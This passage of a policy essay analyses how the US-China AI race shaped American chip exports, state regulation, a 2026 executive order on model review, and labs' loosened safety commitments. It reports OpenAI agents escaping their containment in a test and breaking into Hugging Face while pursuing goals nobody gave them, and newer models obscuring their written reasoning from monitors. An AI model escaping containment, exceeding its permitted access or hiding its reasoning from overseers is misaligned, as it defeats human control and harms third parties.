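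But the same calculation doesn't support every request that people used R1 to justify. Biden's order imposed no waiting period, so revoking it didn't preserve any of the lead. A narrow lead is also a reason to try widening it in ways that don't reduce caution, such as building power lines, before dropping safety tests.

R1 may also have made the lead look narrower than it was. Amodei pointed out that training models to reason was still new and cheap in early 2025, so several companies could make quick gains at once. He expected this to end as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He also judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, a wider gap than the one Sacks gave for R1. By these two estimates, a month's delay would have erased between a tenth and a third of the lead.

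### Whose advice changed

Most of the nine gave the same advice as before and cited R1 as a new reason for it. Sacks and Trump still wanted fewer rules, Nvidia still wanted to sell chips to China, and the House committee still wanted to restrict those sales. Wang said his strategy had not changed, although he emphasized export controls more than he had in his letter. Amodei argued that the new evidence made the policy he already supported more urgent.

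Altman's position changed most clearly. Days after promising to speed up releases, he said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, though not everyone at the company agreed. In March Lehane called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wrote that the country needed both. In August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1 was probably not the only cause, but its popularity gave OpenAI a commercial reason to offer something similar. R1 also made secrecy less valuable, because people could download a good Chinese model even if American ones stayed closed.

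Before R1's release, none of the nine had said what a Chinese model would have to do to change their mind. Amodei's essay came closest to giving such a condition, but he wrote it after the release. His case for the controls would be much weaker if a Chinese lab matched the best American models for far less money than his trend predicts, or built AI smarter than almost all humans with tens of thousands of chips. Sacks gave no comparable condition for restoring any of the rules Trump had revoked.

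## What Washington meant by winning, 2025–2026

By March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the congressional body that had called for a crash programme to acquire AGI, was also studying who would use Chinese AI. Its research paper *Two Loops* (2026) is about China's decision to go "all in" on open-source models and how this strengthens Chinese industry. Trump's officials had moved further in the same direction, talking less about building AGI first and more about getting the rest of the world to use American technology.

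### The May 2025 Senate hearing

The new idea of winning was already prominent on May 8, 2025, when the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, both wanted the world to adopt technology that their companies sell. Smith said the main factor in winning would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Su warned that other countries would turn to other suppliers if they could not get American products.

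The senators largely agreed. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, said that American dominance depended on innovation and adoption. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, wanted "very broad distribution" of American chips. She feared "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese company whose cheap telecoms equipment had spread before American officials tried to remove it. The Senate Commerce Committee press release *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership* presents worldwide adoption as her main goal. She and Cruz had opposed a rule from Biden's last days in office that limited chip sales to much of the world. Cruz said it would have "handed over key markets to China".

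Cruz wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. He said that the American and European economies had been about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50% larger, which he attributed to technology and shale energy. But internet rules don't explain shale. He was arguing that light regulation makes a country richer, and that argument would be the same if China had no AI companies.

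Sam Altman of OpenAI had welcomed regulation when he testified to the Senate two years earlier, but now he said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". When Cruz asked whether the United States was still ahead of China, Altman said yes, but that China was not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Chinese models had looked weak in 2023 and strong after R1, so he may have changed his advice because the lead had narrowed. He may also have changed it because he was now speaking to a Republican Senate under a president who opposed AI rules.

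### The AI Action Plan and market share

The Trump administration made "global dominance" its official aim in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Transformer reports that officials meant to achieve it by spreading American AI widely. They planned to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws, and buy more AI for the government, above all for the military. David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything an AI product depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

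Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". At a conference in September 2025 he said the country needed a "metric for winning" and proposed market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Krishnan was too quick to call the question settled, since by the following spring the administration was preparing for AI models that could help hackers attack power grids and banks.

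Progress toward a market share goal is easier to judge than progress toward AGI, because outsiders can measure whether market share rises or falls, whereas AGI has no agreed definition. If Chan (2026) is right about Chinese policy, market share is also closer to what China wants, so both countries would be competing over adoption.

But Krishnan's metric doesn't specify which market to measure. A country could sell most of the world's AI chips while another country's models ran on them. That possibility became central to a dispute over what to sell to China.

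### Selling chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). The government planned to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales there. That December Trump approved sales of the H200, a much better chip, in exchange for a 25% cut.

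Chris McGuire, a technology specialist, said the next day in the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* that the H200 was six times better than anything China could then get. It was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, and Huawei's published plans did not include a comparable chip until 2028. Biden's officials had feared that China would reach AGI first, so selling it hundreds of thousands of these chips would have seemed to them close to the worst possible policy.

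Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". AMD's Su was more moderate. She agreed that the government should restrict the most advanced chips, but saw an opportunity to spread products based on American technology.

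Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the chip sales to China "mortgaging our future as a country". He thought chips might be the only advantage the United States still had. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the same briefing as McGuire, compared the policy to wanting the nuclear revolution to run on an "American uranium stack". He said Nvidia's chips all came from the same Taiwanese factories, so each one sold to China could mean one fewer for an American buyer. He also said Trump got nothing from Beijing in return.

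McGuire's objection was more damaging because he accepted Sacks's goal that the United States should "flood the zone" with its technology. For him, that meant American chips in American data centres running American models. Chips sold to Alibaba would help it offer Chinese cloud services and Chinese models to the same foreign customers that American companies wanted. On this view, the sales could reduce America's market share even if AGI never came.

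The two sides also disagreed about whether China would stop trying to make its own chips. Michael Horowitz, another speaker, said that flooding the Chinese market had not driven out domestic producers of any other kind of product in the past twenty or thirty years. Jessica Brandt thought Beijing had long ago committed to self-sufficiency for strategic reasons, and that neither selling nor renting chips would change that. She preferred renting because an American company could cut off access later.

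Later events support Horowitz and Brandt. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), citing the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million exporters had requested. But Beijing held up large-scale imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

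On November 17, a week after Huang resigned, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the previous quarter, so there was demand. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which did not want its companies to depend on American chips. Sacks's policy could succeed only if Beijing allowed them to. Because so many chips never arrived, the episode provides little evidence about the critics' other prediction, that the H200 would help Chinese labs catch up.

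The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the practice of Chinese companies using chips in data centres outside China. CNAS (2026) describes the practice as a way around the export controls. So the administration was restricting one route to American computing power while its licences for another were still in force.

### State AI laws and super PACs

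Both sides of the dispute over chips claimed their approach would beat China, but in the fight over state laws, opponents of regulation used that argument more than supporters did. Vice President JD Vance warned an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Two years earlier, as a senator, he had been inclined to agree with Musk that AI called for caution.

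In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Abiri reports that supporters said the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The ban did not become law. Its length was not tied to China's progress, so if Chinese labs had fallen far behind in the second year, states would still have had to wait another eight years to regulate AI.

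Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order against them and a March 2026 set of recommendations to Congress for a single national approach. By early June, members of both parties had drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

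It's hard to see how the Colorado law would affect a race for world market share. A phone company in Indonesia choosing between a Chinese and an American model has no reason to care about Colorado's discrimination rules. The law could matter indirectly if it cost American developers enough to reduce their spending on better models. Anyone arguing this would need to estimate that cost and compare it with the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest companies were spending anyway.

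The pursuit of market share can also be a reason for rules. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI works on AI governance, argued that America's effort would falter if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. She had a commercial interest in saying so, but buyers do choose suppliers partly on trust. Their trust would matter much less in a secret race to AGI.

Companies also spent money on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook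 ads about protecting America's "competitive edge". Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

Yet by May 2026 OpenAI was pushing for some state regulation, and people familiar with the matter told Semafor (2026) that the White House had given the company permission to do so. If any state law might hand the race to China, neither should have wanted this. Both evidently thought some state laws were harmless or useful, which is reasonable but undercuts the advertisements.

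### Accusing critics of helping China

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to a discussion at the Capitol, where he called for more international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

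That June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gave this accusation some support. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. Users in the first group posed as ordinary Americans and wrote short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X next to real news stories about power prices. OpenAI thought these users probably worked for a private Chinese company that had provincial governments as clients.

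Users in the second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. They asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping, and one user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood websites with comments. OpenAI linked this group to a network on X that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users in the group worked for.

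OpenAI's findings are good evidence that some people in China were trying to turn Americans against data centres, but not that anyone listened. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale of how far such campaigns spread. It also called the American argument over data centres "legitimate". It did not report that the operators had influenced Sanders or any other politician, or that they had campaigned for safety tests.

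A week or so later, Rosen (2026) wrote in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who in March had proposed a pause in building data centres, were "playing into Beijing's hands". Rosen called their help unwitting, acknowledged that the campaign seemed to have had little effect, and agreed that some objections to data centres were legitimate. He still thought OpenAI's findings made Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible".

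The findings do not show whether Sanders was right, because Chinese propagandists would spread complaints about electricity bills whether or not data centres were raising them. At most, the findings suggest that somebody in China thinks American data centres are worth opposing. OpenAI was building some of the largest of these and stood to benefit from that conclusion, though it published details that weaken the accusation as well as details that support it.

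### The postponed executive order of May 2026

The administration's plan to test AI models began with Mythos, a new Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Banks and other institutions grew alarmed about what such models could do, according to WRTV's *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led much of the government's response.

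Mitchell reports that some officials wanted to require vetting of every new model, while others wanted to require it only for models from companies seeking government contracts. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a review like the one for new medicines, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him for it.

The draft they settled on was much milder. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe a leaked copy. Most of it told government agencies to strengthen their own computer security and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The part on new models had three steps:

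1. The National Security Agency would lead secret tests to decide which models were dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered".
2. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it.
3. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that they could repair weaknesses before the public release.

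Developers could decline to take part, and the drafters wrote that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the plan. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters wanted the government to go further and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of Republican voters favoured safety tests before release.

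The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21. David Sacks, who had left his government job in March, had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. But on the morning of May 21 he called Trump and warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and hand China the lead. He also feared that a later administration would make the review compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, and industry lobbyists found allies among Hassett's and Vance's staff.

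Trump called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said the order could have been a "blocker". Attendance may also have been a factor, since people familiar with the plans told Nextgov that several chief executives could not come (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Nextgov quotes Trump as claiming "a very substantial standard on AI", while Mitchell quotes him as saying "lead" instead of "standard".

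*AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute had told Congress in April that China was about seven months behind. The ninety-day review would have lasted about two fifths of that time. But it would have delayed a model's release, not work on its successor, and Chinese labs that learn from American models by querying them would have had to wait too. The delay would therefore have mattered mostly for sales, and a company that thought it too expensive could have refused the review.

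Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that 90 days is a real drawback, and concede that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies over others and that voluntary schemes sometimes become compulsory. They think the order is worth these drawbacks because without it the government would still intervene, but case by case and out of public view. The government was already intervening this way. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable, got much less scrutiny.

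On June 2 Trump signed an order that was almost the same as the shelved one. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the maximum period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and that the commerce secretary had gained a role. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still rules out mandatory licensing. Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while the policy analyst Adam Thierer thought it gave officials more ways to control AI.

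So the warning about China shortened the review by at most sixty days but did not prevent it. Thirty days is about a seventh of Mahmood's seven-month lead. If Trump had believed that any review would endanger the lead, he should not have signed this one either. He may have decided that a shorter review was worth the risk, which would be a sensible compromise, but he had not said in May that the length was the problem.

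### Sacks and Trump in January 2025 and May 2026

Sixteen months earlier, Sacks had used the success of DeepSeek's R1 to argue against Biden's AI order. He and Trump both spoke on each occasion, so we can compare what each of them said.

| | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in question | Biden's order: compulsory reports on the most powerful models | Draft order: voluntary review of up to 90 days |
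| Sacks on China | Three to six months behind and catching up fast | Could take the lead if reviews slow American companies |
| Trump on China | R1 is a "wake-up call" | "We're leading China" |
| What Sacks wanted | No Biden order | No review |
| What Trump did | Had already revoked the order | Postponed the order, then signed it with a shorter review |

Both times, Sacks thought the American lead was real but easy to lose, and he opposed rules. Kahn describes him as believing that any federal regulation would harm innovation. Sacks's fears about licensing and a future administration don't depend on China, so he would probably have made the same telephone call if China had been two years behind.

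Trump's description of the race changed from a warning about a competitor to a boast about being ahead, while his first response to the rules stayed the same. A lead of a few months can be described either way, and the facts had changed less than his tone, so his unchanged response did not necessarily ignore them. On Stanford University's measure, the gap between American and Chinese models had grown only from the 2% that Abiri cites to 2.7% in April 2026. Semafor called the American lead "tenuous" in the same week that Trump boasted of it.

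The comparison is therefore a weak test, because it would take a much wider or narrower lead to show whether either man's advice depended on the size of the lead. The comparison does show that Trump could be persuaded to accept some review while claiming to be ahead. Nothing in the record suggests that news from China persuaded him, and Mythos, an American model, was the reason for the order from the beginning.

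### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the report's foreword, they compared these models to Huawei's equipment, as Cantwell had at the 2025 hearing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment.

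Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so China's share of this business by revenue was zero despite the heavy use of its models.

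The chairmen's evidence fits a race for market share better than a race to AGI. American labs had the most capable models and were still losing customers at home. The effect on the race depends on how one defines winning:

| Event | Building AGI first | American chips everywhere | American chips, cloud services and models everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells H200s to Alibaba | Loss | Gain | Gain in chips, probable loss in the rest |
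| Beijing keeps H200s out | Gain | Loss | Loss in chips, probable gain in the rest |
| Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States | Little effect | Gain, if the servers use American chips | Loss in models |

Airbnb's use of Qwen could thus count as a success by Sacks's preferred measure, Chinese AI running on American chips, but the chairmen treated it as a danger. The Commerce Department had also approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba. Many of them may never have reached the company, and nobody has shown that they helped train the models Airbnb uses, but a government can't easily approve chip sales to a company while warning its customers away from it.

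The chairmen also made a security argument that does not depend on market share. In September an American lab had reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier. Anyone could download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their example implies a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six. It is more alarming that a dangerous ability became available to everyone so soon after an American company had judged it too risky to release.

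The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A foreign supplier can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, and the chairmen accepted that running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But companies eventually need newer models. Some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered keeping the best models at home. DoorDash's six months suggest that changing suppliers would be expensive but possible.

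According to the chairmen, American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the alternative as "expensive or proprietary U.S. models". Safety rules are not the reason those models are expensive or proprietary, and a 30-day or even 90-day review of new models would not explain why DoorDash preferred a model it could download for free.

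The chairmen therefore asked for more government involvement. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their twelve recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models, records of which AI components a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. These recommendations make sense in a race for market share. But the open-weight programme would bring back Meta's old difficulty, because Chinese companies could download the new models as freely as American companies like DoorDash.

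## Labs loosen their promises, then ask for a slowdown, 2025–2026

AI companies also set rules for themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote several of theirs in 2025 and 2026. Some of the new versions made a company's caution depend on what its competitors did. Between September and December 2026, leaders of both companies said AI was advancing too fast and asked for limits that would apply to everyone.

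### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models could cause severe harm and what safeguards they need. In April 2025 it added a provision allowing it to relax its own requirements if another frontier lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

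This reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, it matters less whether OpenAI's model refuses them. The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because each careless lab adds its own risk. If one lab has a 5% chance of losing control of a model, and a second lab that had been safe lowers its standards until its risk is the same, the chance of at least one such accident rises from 5% to almost 10%.

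In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. The 2025 provision allowed OpenAI to become less careful if a rival was careless. If every lab adopted the same provision, the least careful lab would largely set the standard for the rest.

Anthropic's founders also justified building frontier models by arguing that doing so would influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish its safety methods, and competitors would copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

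Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A company can set an example without being first, so his argument does not depend on having a close rival. But he concedes that the example works better if Anthropic leads, and that a leader speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore reduces the danger overall only if the benefit of its example outweighs the harm of that acceleration. His stories about recruits are evidence only that the example works.

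In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

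Anthropic's caution now depended explicitly on the size of its lead, as a leader's does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Few people who make race arguments state such a condition. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading. If two labs were almost level, each could believe the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay, even though the model predicts the most danger in a close race.

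### OpenAI's mission statement and principles

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in the company's tax filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Purpose | Words about safety | Words about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity; share plans openly | "safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
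| 2018–2020 | Much the same, without the line about sharing plans | "safe AI technology" | Same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same, plus "safely" | Same |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | None |

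Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the latest change, took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The removal of "safely" is weak evidence for Ebrahim's view, because the word had appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 filings, although all the earlier ones mentioned safe AI. The 2024 sentence is also almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, but there OpenAI immediately added that it would try to build safe AGI.

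The words about money are better evidence of what had changed. In late 2024 OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new investment that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. After that, it would have been hard to keep telling the tax authorities that it had no need to make a profit. None of the statements mentions China or a competitor, though competition may have contributed by raising the cost of staying at the frontier.

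On April 26, 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. The new principles omit the stop-and-assist clause, but the Charter page on OpenAI's website still carried it in August 2026.

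Altman promised in the new document to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles changed. He did not mention the clause there or explain which document took priority, so readers could not tell whether the old promise still held.

He did write that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have given up its own attempt to build AGI if a good rival was close to succeeding, whereas under the new principle it would wait until somebody solved a problem and then carry on. OpenAI is more likely to make this smaller sacrifice, because it doesn't have to decide that a competitor deserves to win.

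Earlier that month, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If nobody should have it, there is less reason to race for it. But The Decoder observed that Altman wrote about giving people access to AGI and did not discuss having many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore share its products with everyone and remain the central provider.

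### Claude Mythos Preview and the bad-actor argument

In April 2026 Anthropic cited the threat of bad actors as a reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic expected that others would soon have equally capable models and that some would be careless, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

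Anthropic's warning was more precise than those of 2023, when opponents of a pause said that unnamed "bad guys" would catch up. Anthropic expected hacking ability in particular to spread soon. About five months later, Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched Mythos at building cyberattacks, so the warning was largely right.

By then Anthropic had also widened access. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class. Anthropic added safeguards that limited what users could do with the public model, but selected defenders' exclusive access to this class of model ended after about two months.

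The same argument can justify building such models quickly. Defenders get a head start only if a careful company builds the model first, so a lab can say that it must hurry to build a dangerous model and then wait before selling it. If no lab had built Mythos when Anthropic did, software companies would have had fewer tools for repairing flaws, but attackers might also have waited longer for theirs. The five-month gap shows that other developers were close behind, but not when they would have built a similar model if Anthropic had gone more slowly, particularly if they learned from American models.

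### The appeals of September 2026

Anthropic published a paper on competition with China four months before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown. The company wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that their main task was not to squander their advantage in computing power. In June, Amodei presented international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls against autocracies.

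During a test, OpenAI's agents then escaped from the system meant to contain them and broke into another company, the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts more than 17,000 separate actions in the attack, which lasted a weekend. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development but later resumed training and testing the same models after what the campaigners call "partial remediation".

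On September 2, the day before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Altman told Axios that the company would probably now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. He said he was not reacting to a single incident and that rapid progress was enough reason to be careful. In the remarks Axios published, he asked nothing of China or other labs. He predicted slower releases but did not commit to a particular delay, and he also promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon.

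Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist went further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given what was at stake (Pachocki, 2026). He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, which governments or outside auditors could enforce.

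The technical reason Pachocki gave for his alarm was that OpenAI's main way of checking a model's intentions, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, was becoming less reliable. The company avoids training models on whether this reasoning looks good, so that they have no incentive to hide a bad plan. But newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, and can do more without writing anything down.

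He also saw AI taking over more of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. At OpenAI, AI was speeding up the research but not yet running it. Company figures reported by Fortune (2026) show that in mid-August its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

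Pachocki did not name China or any competitor, but he still used competition as a justification. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that greatly accelerating such research might be the wrong choice for researchers collectively. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but not what would make it necessary. He thought the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that defenders would need powerful AI to counter other people's AI, much as Anthropic had argued about Mythos.

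Some people inside the labs thought these promises were too weak. On September 8 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports both statements.

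### Amodei's first plan

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved AI. One reason was that AI had been progressing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents had worked together towards goals nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

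He proposed three steps, though companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

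In September, Anthropic asked for a slower pace of AI development without promising to slow down itself. It committed to the first step, which involves evaluators, without waiting for others. That step could make later promises easier to check, but it does not slow a lab down.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since the pause letter of 2023. He wrote that models then were too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from extra time. This is a good answer to anyone who says he should have supported a pause for alignment research in 2023. But the letter's organisers had wanted to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and legislators could have started on rules for testing and audits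 before agents were able to hack.

Amodei hoped the plan would gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, but the American lead over China was probably shorter than that.

In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood estimated that American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese labs. If Chinese labs keep up their present speed, American labs can delay reaching a given level of ability by at most that long and still be first. A longer delay requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

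Amodei proposed talks with China while keeping the export controls. After DeepSeek's R1, he had told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead could give American labs perhaps six months to spend on safety. He has therefore been fairly consistent in arguing that a lead is useful because it allows caution. By his own earlier example, though, a seven-month lead would give labs only a couple of months.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Parekh also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman said OpenAI would adopt similar steps, and later that month he asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

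### A proposed law and a proposed limit

On November 30 Amodei called for Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the labs. He also wanted speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole.

Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has benefits, and that he believed people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. This condition for stopping does not depend on China, but it is vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the good outcome without arguing for it. Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning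 superintelligence, but neither he nor Amodei treated that as a reason to stop.

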